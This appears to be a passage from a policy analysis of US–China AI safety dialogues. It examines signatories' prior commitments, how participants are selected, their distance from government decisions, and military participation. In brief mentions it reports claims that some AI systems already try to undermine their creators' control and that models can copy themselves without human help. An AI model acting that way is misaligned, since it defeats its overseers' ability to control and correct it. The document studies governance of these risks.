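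A checker should take some care when using large public letters as evidence. The Future of Life Institute checks email addresses, filters out duplicates and marks a signature as "verified" when it has been in direct contact with the person or has found a public declaration. The checker should rely on the verified names, particularly for anyone famous. The superintelligence statement has more than 134,000 signatures, so a name on it is weaker evidence of expertise than a name on a short list would be.

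### How many had signed before they came

The extinction-risk statement is the best of the four for testing whether IDAIS participants agreed before they met. It came out before all the meetings, and its list of signatories is public and detailed. The red lines call and the superintelligence statement appeared after the Shanghai meeting, so they can show prior commitment only for the London meeting.

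The table leaves out the organisers' staff. The figures for the extinction-risk statement are minimums, because its list of signatories is very long and Chinese names in Latin letters are easy to miss. People could also sign after the launch, so a careful checker would use a copy of the list saved before the relevant meeting.

| | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
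| Signatories | 17 | 22 | 26 | 28 |
| Had signed an earlier IDAIS statement | – | 9 | 14 | 17 |
| Had signed the extinction-risk statement | 9 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Had signed either | 9 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Extinction-risk signatories among those working in China | 2 of 4 | 2 of 13 | 1 of 11 | 2 of 15 |
| Extinction-risk signatories among those working elsewhere | 7 of 13 | 8 of 9 | 7 of 15 | 9 of 13 |

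By July 2025, at least 20 of the 28 had already signed a similar warning. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at Fudan, brings the count to 21. He was new to IDAIS in Shanghai, but in May 2024 he had co-written an expert warning to world leaders with Xue Lan, Hadfield, Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song (University of Oxford, 2024). The other seven, six of whom worked in China, had not signed any of these earlier texts.

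Even a count of seven is probably too high. Pan Xudong is one of the seven, but in December 2024 he led research at Fudan reporting that existing AI models could copy themselves without human help. Researchers usually express concern in papers and talks long before anyone asks them to sign a letter, so a checker should search for the other six names in Chinese as well as English.

The last two rows of the table show that, over all four meetings, 14 of the 28 people who worked outside China had signed the extinction-risk statement, compared with 3 of the 25 who worked in China. These figures give critics good grounds to say that the participants who worked outside China already agreed, but much weaker grounds to say so of those who worked in China, at least for the first meeting each person attended.

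The difference has innocent explanations. A Chinese professor might share the worry but hesitate to sign a statement from an American campaign group, or might never receive the invitation. The pool of likely signatories was also small at first. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a few scientists in the late 2010s, and says that invitations to international forums and statements then brought senior Chinese figures into the discussion. If that is right, the dialogues and letters may have helped create some of the Chinese concern that people now take them to reveal.

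### Matching the warning to the proposal

A general worry about extinction doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy, as the three chief executives have shown. So the test is stronger when the earlier text contains the same proposal as the later one.

For example, nine of the 22 people who signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024 had already signed a call for "clear red lines" five months earlier, in the Oxford statement. That statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces in full, asked for any AI system that crossed a line to be shut down at once, along with every copy. The Beijing statement, which news reports treated as a new agreement, added a list of the lines themselves and 13 more signatories, nine of whom worked in China.

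The same check helps with the digital economy dialogue of October 2025, whose participants also recommended red lines. Liang Zheng, one of the two Tsinghua specialists in the Chinese delegation, is listed as an initial signatory of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched the month before. At least one participant therefore supported red lines before the dialogue, though nothing suggests that the American delegates had signed anything similar.

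### What people outside the dialogues think

The largest survey of AI researchers suggests that their views vary enough for organisers' choice of participants to matter. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. They disagreed about whether AI progress should be faster or slower, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority.

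A random group of such researchers could probably have agreed to ask for more safety research, but it would have found it much harder to agree with the Oxford signatories that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The survey dates from late 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that opinions may well have moved closer to those of the participants. The survey also pools researchers from many countries. Judging the Chinese participants would require a survey of researchers working in China, with questions about specific policies as well as general fears.

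Consultations before a 2026 session on AI governance give a rough idea of how governments' priorities differ from those of other groups. Brookings reports that the consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. People who write submissions are not a random sample either. But if that division is real, experts from two countries can easily agree about safety while both their governments care more about something else.

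The closest comparison between dialogue participants and experienced negotiators is Kimmel's poll of seven former US officials and six dialogue participants on twelve topics. Both groups valued cooperation, but the participants thought it was more feasible than the officials did on nearly every topic.

The participants also saw the topics as more urgent. When Kimmel combined the scores for value and feasibility, the highest-scoring topics included AI's potential to help people obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and threats from non-state groups. He thinks these scored well because people can discuss them in technical terms and because the two governments' interests mostly coincide. The former officials seem to share much of the participants' concern, but not their optimism about negotiating.

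With only six respondents, one person can change the result. Participants scored each topic from 1 to 5, so if one of them raised a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by a third of a point. Scores were more hopeful on nearly every topic, but these are not a dozen separate findings, because the same six people gave all the scores and one or two optimists would raise the average on every topic. Referrals may also have made the participants more alike, because people often recommend colleagues who think as they do.

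The choice of topics may have mattered too. Kimmel took some of them from the paper by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues. Saad Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, so the former officials were partly scoring topics that an IDAIS organiser had helped to write. They might have proposed different topics if asked for their own. The officials were also all American, so the poll can suggest that participants are more hopeful than former American negotiators, but it contains no evidence about former Chinese negotiators.

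### How the room fills with people who agree

A meeting can be one-sided without anyone planning it, partly because its stated purposes affect who is invited and who accepts. FAR.AI's announcement of the Oxford meeting, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), lists the meeting's purposes as building a shared understanding of the risks, informing talks between governments and laying the ground for cooperation to prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction. A researcher who considers extinction by AI a fantasy has little reason to spend three days at such a meeting, and the organisers have little reason to invite them.

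Organisers also invite people they know. Most conferences do this, and a stranger's invitation to discuss national security with foreigners would probably get few replies. At the time of the Oxford meeting, Heide and one of the signatories, Elizabeth Seger, were both research scholars at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Toby Ord, who signed in Beijing, sits on the Centre's board. Host institutions bring their own people as well. Five of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai worked for one of the two local hosts, and the president of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, signed there.

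The funders share the concern about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants to the Forum worth $1,167,513, made under the foundation's work on risks from advanced AI. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and 2026. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, and Jason Burnett, chair of the Packard Foundation's board, are both on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories. There is no sign that either foundation chose the participants. But a foundation that funds work on AI risk will tend to support organisers who think the risk is real, and those organisers will tend to know others who think so too.

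Travel narrows the group further. Only 4 people who worked in China signed in Oxford, compared with 13 at the next meeting, in Beijing. Organisers may have invited more people the second time, but distance must account for some of the change. A Chinese scholar needs time, money, a visa and often an employer's permission to attend a meeting in England. Those who attend are usually senior or already have foreign connections.

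Language probably has a similar effect, particularly when the most useful conversations take place over dinner without an interpreter. Several of the regular Chinese participants have spent years abroad. Yao taught at Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua, and Fu Ying was China's ambassador in London. Such people are very good at helping the two sides understand each other, but they may be poor guides to what an official who has spent a whole career in a Beijing ministry would accept.

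The last filter is the decision at the end of the meeting whether to sign. According to an article on Tsinghua University's website, more than 20 scientists and governance experts came to the Oxford meeting and some of them signed the statement. Only 19 people signed, including organisers' staff, so at least two attendees must have decided not to sign.

Organisers can instead let governments choose the participants. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of scientific evidence that governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Governments can nominate people who already agree with Bengio, and he and the other experts kept full control of the text, but the organisers did not pick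 the panel from their own acquaintances.

A more varied group can also produce a different text. In March 2026 The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures, published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a declaration with 16 signatories. Four of them had signed IDAIS statements: Bengio, Russell, Robinson and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The rest included Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman, scholars known for their work on AI's social effects. The declaration covers the dangers of biological and nuclear weapons alongside mass surveillance, misinformation and the electricity and water that data centres consume. It doesn't mention loss of control over AI, the subject of the whole Shanghai statement eight months earlier. Bengio, Russell and Zeng presumably still worried about it, but they were now writing with people who had other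 priorities.

### Two replies to the critics

Defenders of the dialogues can answer that the meetings need returning participants, because people from rival countries must meet several times before they speak candidly. A series that replaced all its guests each year would spend the first day of each meeting on introductions. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could hardly have produced a shared glossary in a single weekend.

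This is a good reason to keep inviting the same people. If growing trust also made harder agreements possible, later statements should contain commitments that earlier ones could not. The IDAIS record is mixed. The requests became more detailed after the first meeting, but the Oxford signatories, many of whom were meeting as a group for the first time, had already asked governments to require developers to register powerful models and undergo independent audits. They also wanted leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Later meetings added signatories, but it is hard to argue that their requests were bolder.

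The other reply is that experts may agree because the evidence is good. A panel of lung specialists who had all campaigned against smoking would do badly on both tests and still be right about smoking. Hinton and Bengio both said in 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting, that the speed of recent progress had changed their minds. An earlier signature may mean only that someone looked at the evidence sooner than others.

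This reply is correct, and it is why neither test can show that a statement is false, but it applies better to some parts of a statement than to others. The Shanghai signatories claimed that some AI systems already try to undermine their creators' control, and they cited examples that any competent researcher could examine, so their agreement on that point may owe a great deal to evidence. But no experiment could show that companies should spend a third of their research money on safety rather than a fifth. The researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey also knew the technology well, and they disagreed about whether progress should speed up or slow down. When everyone who signs a statement agrees on a question like that, the choice of whom to invite is probably part of the reason.

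## Measuring how close participants are to state decisions

A statement is more surprising when a newcomer had to be persuaded to sign it, but that newcomer may still have no influence on any government. The spreadsheet therefore needs a column for distance from power, the number of steps between a participant and someone who can decide what a state does. Public records rarely have enough detail for an exact count, but most people fit one of six levels.

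| Level | Position | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes the decision | A current post with the power to act |
| 1 | Drafts for the decider or briefs them | An official record of the briefing, or a job in the decider's office |
| 2 | Sits on a formal advisory body | The government's own list of members |
| 3 | Held public office before | The title and dates of the post |
| 4 | Advises officials or legislators informally | Testimony, or a readout that names the participant |
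| 5 | Has no known access | A proper search that found nothing |

The checker should choose the lowest number that the evidence supports and note which state it refers to, since someone can be close to one government and have no ties to another. A biography that says only "has advised several governments" supports a score no lower than 4. Private conversations leave no record, so a participant may be closer to decisions than the score indicates. The levels are also only a rough order. A former minister who dines with the current one may matter more than a member of a committee that meets once a year, so an average of a delegation's scores would not be meaningful.

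Two corrections can each add a step to a participant's distance from a state decision. One applies when the participant's access covers the wrong subject, so the checker has to specify the subject before scoring. The scores below concern what a state will require of frontier AI, or agree with another state about it. A professor who advises a ministry on its research budget would therefore be scored one step further away.

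The other correction applies to people who lost access when the government changed. Dennis Blair, a former US Director of National Intelligence, starts at 3. He held the post under Barack Obama, so later changes of administration move him to 4.

Participants can also lose access without an election. CAISI's founding director resigned soon after Donald Trump returned to office. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. Anyone whose access depended on knowing the head of CAISI would have had to rebuild it both times. In China, where leaders don't face contested elections, a purge can cut off a participant's contacts just as abruptly.

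### Who decides on AI in Washington and Beijing

Neither government has a single office in charge of AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026) maps the agencies involved on both sides, but the American side has changed considerably since then.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks, which grew out of trade negotiations he was already running. In September he discussed AI in New York with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for trade with the United States (ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS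 News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

In October, Trump created a task force on domestic AI policy called the Super Intelligence Force, after his administration's term for AI. Jay Clayton, who now holds Blair's old post, leads it with three other officials. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force has no statutory authority, so its power depends on Trump's support and its members' existing posts (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It also has to reconcile "fiercely divided" Cabinet factions (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). A participant who knows one faction well may therefore be a poor guide to what the administration will do.

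In Beijing, several of Xi's most senior colleagues are each responsible for part of AI policy. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, sits on the commission above the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator with which AI companies have to register generative AI services. Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning, and Zhang Guoqing oversees industry. The Asia Society thinks Xi has divided the work deliberately, and warns that some of the people with the most influence over AI may rarely meet foreigners.

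| Role | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Donald Trump | Xi Jinping |
| Leads the AI talks | Scott Bessent | He Lifeng |
| Shares responsibility for AI policy | Jay Clayton and the other members of the Super Intelligence Force | Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Zhang Guoqing |
| Can restrict a model | Commerce Department, through export controls | Cyberspace Administration, through registration |
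| Conducts ordinary diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Tests frontier models | CAISI, and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |

The armed forces and intelligence services have parts to play in both countries, but they need a separate check.

IDAIS signatories with listed posts appear in only one cell of this table, the one for Chinese institutions that test models.

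### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for a situation in which the people who understand advanced models are not the ones with the authority to make decisions. To reach an agreement that works, a government has to test models, judge the risks to national security, weigh the effects on industry, conduct the diplomacy and get approval from its top leaders. Each government has people who can do some of these things, but no institution that combines them. Two presidents can therefore announce that they want an agreement and still have nobody below them who can work out its terms and keep it going.

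CAISI is the clearest American example. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, and it has more expertise in such testing than any other part of the US government. But the arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI can only make recommendations. It doesn't license models and can't stop a company from releasing one. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks.

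China's foreign ministry can negotiate and set out broad principles, but it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the internet regulator, the state planning commission, the police or the armed forces. A Chinese diplomat could therefore agree in good faith to a limit on AI that the ministry could not impose.

Putting Bessent and He in charge has supplied some of the missing authority but not expertise, since both are economic officials. Ahead of November's talks in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. This work needs people who understand the tests and can recognise a serious incident. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, according to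 EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Giving those jobs to people from the bottom row of the table would be a better sign of progress than having a senior official open the meeting.

The gap probably explains less than the Asia Society suggests. Its main historical example is the official AI dialogue held in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one. The channel lapsed after Trump returned to office, and the Asia Society thinks this was primarily because generalists had staffed it. But Trump rescinded Joe Biden's main executive order on AI within hours of taking office, and he might well have dropped a dialogue staffed by engineers too.

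Governments can also agree on some principles without anyone testing or measuring anything. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Who takes part in the dialogues matters much more for proposals like the IDAIS London statement's thresholds of cyber capability, because somebody would have to test each model and somebody else would have to delay its release.

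Governments can still act alone despite the gap. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, even though no American agency licenses models.

The gap makes participants' lack of power seem less like the organisers' fault, because organisers can't invite an official who both understands and controls frontier models if neither government has one.

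### CAISI and its Chinese counterpart

CnAISDA is the closest thing China has to CAISI, but it is a network rather than an agency. Its members include parts of Tsinghua University, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks. Several of them test models, but CnAISDA itself does not.

The fullest account of the network's origins is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study. When Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, some of China's leading AI thinkers began to want one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, comments by Max Tegmark prompted several Chinese panellists to say they liked the idea. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety.

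It was unclear who would run a Chinese AI safety institute, and several groups seemed to be competing for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent the national body. That September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". CnAISDA was launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. It was a coalition, so the government did not have to choose one group.

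Singer and colleagues doubt that the new body, CnAISDA, has much influence within China. They suspect that Beijing supported it mainly to secure a place in international discussions. They found no sign of dedicated staff or a separate budget, whereas Britain's institute had begun with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its telephone number was at Tsinghua. Its name also seems to vary with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

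In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the state planning commission, became the first official to confirm publicly that the government supports CnAISDA (Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025)). But later that year the Carnegie researchers found that CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own, and judged that it had taken little substantive action on risks that could affect the whole world (AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*).

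They had seen one encouraging sign in April 2025, when the Politburo, the party's 24 most senior officials, held a study session on AI. The official summary called for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the officials. He had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI, but that summer he warned that AI capable of improving itself might escape human control, so he seems to share the main worry of the dialogues' participants. Because he came from outside the familiar circle of experts, it is harder to credit CnAISDA's leaders with the Politburo's interest.

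A meeting between CAISI and CnAISDA would therefore bring together American officials who can't regulate and Chinese experts who mostly don't work for the government. They could still usefully compare tests. The Asia Society hopes that official talks will push China to concentrate its testing in a few CnAISDA members and give those members more power.

There has been little such contact so far. The Asia Society found that US officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. The law explains some of the reluctance. Washington has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts American trade with listed organisations. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but cautious officials may avoid it because they are unsure what would count as technology transfer.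 Other governments have been less hesitant. Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing academy on testing models for weaknesses.

Despite this, the Asia Society argues that the same Chinese community is the most likely source of the working-level expertise and trust that an official channel will need. The Asia Society has an interest in this conclusion, since it takes part in a Track 1.5 dialogue with China. Its point about expertise is still convincing, because the Chinese institutions that test frontier models belong to this community and the foreign ministry already relies heavily on outside experts. Its point about trust is weaker, because the trust that Yao and Russell may have built over years of meetings gives Bessent no particular reason to trust He Lifeng.

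### Scoring six participants

The table applies the scale to six well-known participants in the dialogues. Bengio has two rows because his access to the two governments differs so much.

| Participant | State | Main evidence | Level | Correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | China | Adviser to the State Council; national committee on AI governance | 2 | None | 2 |
| Zeng Yi | China | Member of the same committee | 2 | None | 2 |
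| Fu Ying | China | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | 3 | Subject, +1 | 4 |
| Andrew Yao | China | Meeting with a Politburo member | 4 | None | 4 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Britain | Heads a report that the government commissioned | 2 | None | 2 |
| Yoshua Bengio | United States | Senate testimony in 2023 | 4 | Government, +1 | 5 |
| Stuart Russell | United States | Senate testimony in 2023 | 4 | Government, +1 | 5 |

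Of the four Chinese participants, Xue has the strongest claim to being close to state decisions. Under his chairmanship, the committee published ethical norms in 2021 that called for AI to remain under human control. Singer and colleagues describe the chairmanship in the past tense, but the Asia Society, writing a year later, uses the present, so a checker should confirm whether he still holds it. He would score 2 either way because he advises China's cabinet.

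Zeng gets the same score as an ordinary member, which shows how crude the scale is. He has also briefed the UN Security Council, but that brings him closer to the UN than to the Chinese government. The Asia Society is watching whether he joins the Chinese team in the official talks, as a sign of how the government will approach them. If he joined, his score would change to 1.

Fu gets the extra step, even though she has been a vice minister, because her closest ties are to a ministry that can't direct the bodies responsible for AI and doesn't lead the current talks. She would keep her 3 if the question were how China might word a diplomatic text.

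Yao is the hardest to place. Xi has written him a public letter praising his scientific work, but there is no sign that Xi asks his advice on safety. In July 2025 Yao met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member, and the official account of the meeting mentions AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton also attended, on what appears to have been his first visit to China, so an invitation did not prove regular access. Yao would move to 2 if CnAISDA turned out to advise the government regularly.

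Britain chose Bengio to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. The work continued after Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, so his access has survived a change of government. In Washington, he and Russell testified at the same Senate hearing in July 2023, but both the presidency and control of the Senate have changed hands since. Their scores of 5 mean this access has probably lapsed, though either man may still have contacts in Washington who don't appear in any record.

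### Influence or supervision

On these scores, the Chinese participants are closer to their own government than Russell is to his. Six famous people are a poor sample, but other evidence supports this. Some Chinese signatories work for institutions that test models for the state or advise it, and IDAIS has reported sessions with senior Chinese officials but none with American ones. The critics' claim about access is therefore noticeably weaker for the Chinese participants than for the American ones. Still, the Chinese participants are not close to state decisions, since none of the four scores 0 or 1. Zheng, who had signed none of the first three IDAIS statements, reached 1 by briefing the Politburo.

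Participants who are close to the government can both influence it and come under pressure from it. Singer and colleagues write that policy ideas often reach China's leadership through academics, some of whom advise senior leaders. They add that university presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. Xue can advise the State Council because of these close ties, which also give the party some control over what his colleagues study.

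One way to look for independence is to compare what a person says with the official line. Premier Li Qiang has argued that humanity should always control AI. Yao went much further at a Shanghai conference in 2024, saying, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He didn't need instructions to say that, and an official protecting the party's message would probably have preferred a calmer statement.

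Fu's role is harder to determine. When she announced CnAISDA, she disputed Bengio's warnings about open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness makes problems easier to detect. This is a respectable argument that many Western researchers also make. But it also suits China, whose companies are among the leading developers of open models, so her position can't show whether she was influencing the official view or repeating it.

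Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* presents the views that Chinese scholars published around the May 2026 summit. It sensibly notes that these views help shape the domestic debate but are not government policy.

Supervision also changes what outsiders can infer from a signature. Russell can sign whatever he likes, so his signature is good evidence of what he thinks but almost no evidence of what the US government will accept. When a prominent scholar at a party-run university signs a text calling for red lines and keeps both the post and the invitations, the authorities have probably at least tolerated it. That is some evidence about the Chinese state, but tolerating a professor's signature is a much smaller commitment than accepting the limits in the text.

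## Checking for soldiers and intelligence officers

Judging by the titles in the archived IDAIS lists, no serving military or intelligence officer signed any of the first four statements. Critics tend to assume that the same is true of AI safety dialogues in general. But Xu wrote in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals. Xu added that scientists and companies had very little part in them, and thought this could lead the dialogues to concentrate on national security and neglect technical questions.

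The complaint came partly from an insider, Sun Chenghao, who is the second author of a version of the article in China-US Focus, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024). Sun is a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which runs the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and spoke at that dialogue's tenth round less than two weeks after the article appeared. But Xu and Sun give no figures. They also list Concordia AI's newsletter among their resources, and Concordia AI had already reached the same conclusion from its database, so the two should probably count as one finding.

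Both complaints can be right, because there are two kinds of dialogue with different participants. IDAIS and similar meetings bring together AI scientists, who mainly discuss whether people can keep control of advanced systems and prevent their misuse. The security dialogues bring together former officials, retired officers and defence scholars, who began by discussing how armed forces use AI and how an accident might start a war. Few of the dialogues in Concordia AI's database dealt mainly with frontier AI, so anyone counting dialogues will find mostly diplomats and defence specialists, although the best-known statements come mostly from computer scientists.

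### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

At the Brookings Institution's webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, traced the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue to a session on AI at a peace forum in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, who chairs CISS, and the first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue when he worked at Brookings, said at the webinar that he had feared an arms race in which neither country understood what the other intended. By June 2026 the two institutions had held 14 rounds, two more than Li counted.

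The first three rounds were confidential until December 2020, when *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described the discussions. John Allen, then president of Brookings, is a retired Marine general who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan. The teams asked whether some targets should be off-limits to AI-enabled weapons and how much human oversight those weapons need. They also asked whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data, which could make a weapon mistake civilian targets for military ones. The Chinese experts proposed sorting weapons into five levels of autonomy. Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". That wording would probably allow most weapons that either country wants to build.

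The teams also used exercises, many of them designed by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. She told the webinar that she wrote each incident so that either country could have caused it. When the teams met in person, she could put Americans and Chinese on the same side and have them work out how to stop an AI system's mistake from escalating a war. Meserole thought some of the most useful work was in the memos on how AI systems fail, which the teams sent each other before the early rounds. He said this exchange weakened a common argument for haste, that there is no point in being careful if the rival doesn't understand the dangers.

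CISS publishes readouts that name the hosts, session chairs and main speakers. Six of the people named have clear ties to armed forces or intelligence services.

| Participant | Security connection | Status at the time | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Allen (US) | Marine Corps general | Retired | Fifth, online, 2021 |
| Colin Kahl (US) | Under secretary of defense for policy | Former official | Eighth, Milan, 2023, and several later ones |
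| Tucker Hamilton (US) | Chief of AI test and operations, US Air Force | Former post | Twelfth, Munich, 2025 |
| Jackie Kerr (US) | National Defense University, part of the Pentagon | Employed there | Tenth, Bali, 2024 |
| Zhu Qichao (China) | National University of Defense Technology, part of the Chinese armed forces | Employed there | Fifth and eighth |
| Liu Chong (China) | China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Employed there | Tenth, Bali, 2024 |

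Three of the four Americans had left their security posts, while both Chinese participants still worked for security institutions. CISS called Zhu the Chinese project lead in 2021. The Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), a US government report, described CICIR as a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's top intelligence agency. More recently, CSIS, a Washington think tank, has called it both an affiliate and a bureau of the ministry.

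None of this proves that a serving officer took part. CISS gives no rank for Zhu, and military universities in both countries employ civilians. Liu may be a scholar who has never handled classified information. The spreadsheet therefore needs separate columns for rank and employer. For the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, it shows participants employed by security institutions but no confirmed serving officers.

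The readouts also support Xu's complaint. CISS (2024) named 13 of the more than 30 people who attended the Bali round, and none of the 13 had a title in AI research. The only one from an AI company was Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of geopolitics and security. Some of the people it didn't name may have been scientists, but they didn't chair the sessions or give the main speeches.

Even this dialogue can't show what either military would accept. When a journalist asked the webinar panel how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, Schneider said that nobody on the panel or in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. She added that the United States had published policies on the subject, while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for similar public statements from China.

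R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in the dialogue, said on his podcast with Ryan Hass that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues and that the dialogue depends on mutual interest instead. He said both countries fear an unintended conflict and worry that terrorists or criminals will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hass added that some rounds seem to achieve nothing before a later one makes sudden progress. Both men have put years into the dialogue, so they are not neutral judges of its value, but they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the mistrust. Several of the worries Edelman lists concern third parties. Neither army gives anything up by agreeing that terrorists shouldn't have biological weapons, so this agreement is weak evidence that either army would limit itself.

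The dialogue's subjects have also moved closer to those of IDAIS. CISS (2024) reported a session on catastrophic risks from advanced AI at the Venice round that October. By February 2026, according to CISS (2026), more than 40 participants were discussing loss of control and alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who both signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, also spoke at the twelfth round, according to CISS (2025). The Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted IDAIS in Venice, helped to fund the early rounds, according to Brookings. Because of this overlap, warnings about loss of control from participants in both dialogues would not be entirely independent.

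### Other dialogues with military participants

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts, spent two years consulting experts on a draft code of conduct for military AI. The participants were academics and former officials from the United States, China, Europe and Latin America, with backgrounds in the armed forces, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. The organisers wanted to get away from public positions and find limits that people might accept before these weapons became too common to restrict. This mix is much closer to what critics of IDAIS want. But the Centre's summary gives no names or numbers, so the group may have included only one person with an intelligence background.

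A similar group then worked on how armed forces should test AI. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on 22 practices after nearly two years of discussion. Earlier meetings had included former military and intelligence officials, and some participants came from Russia. The group wanted armed forces to test systems in conditions close to real operations, allow for enemies who try to deceive them, and look for catastrophic errors in advance. It also wanted governments to consider standards for investigating serious incidents, and to publish parts of their testing methods.

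DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) gives a rare account of how such a group works. The Americans who went to Thailand included Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who spoke anonymously. DefenseScoop does not name the organiser, but the group was finishing standards for testing military AI and planned to take up chemical and biological weapons next. Both details fit INHR as the organiser, since it published the full white paper and had just added biology to its own series. A checker should confirm who organised the Thailand meeting before counting it as a separate dialogue.

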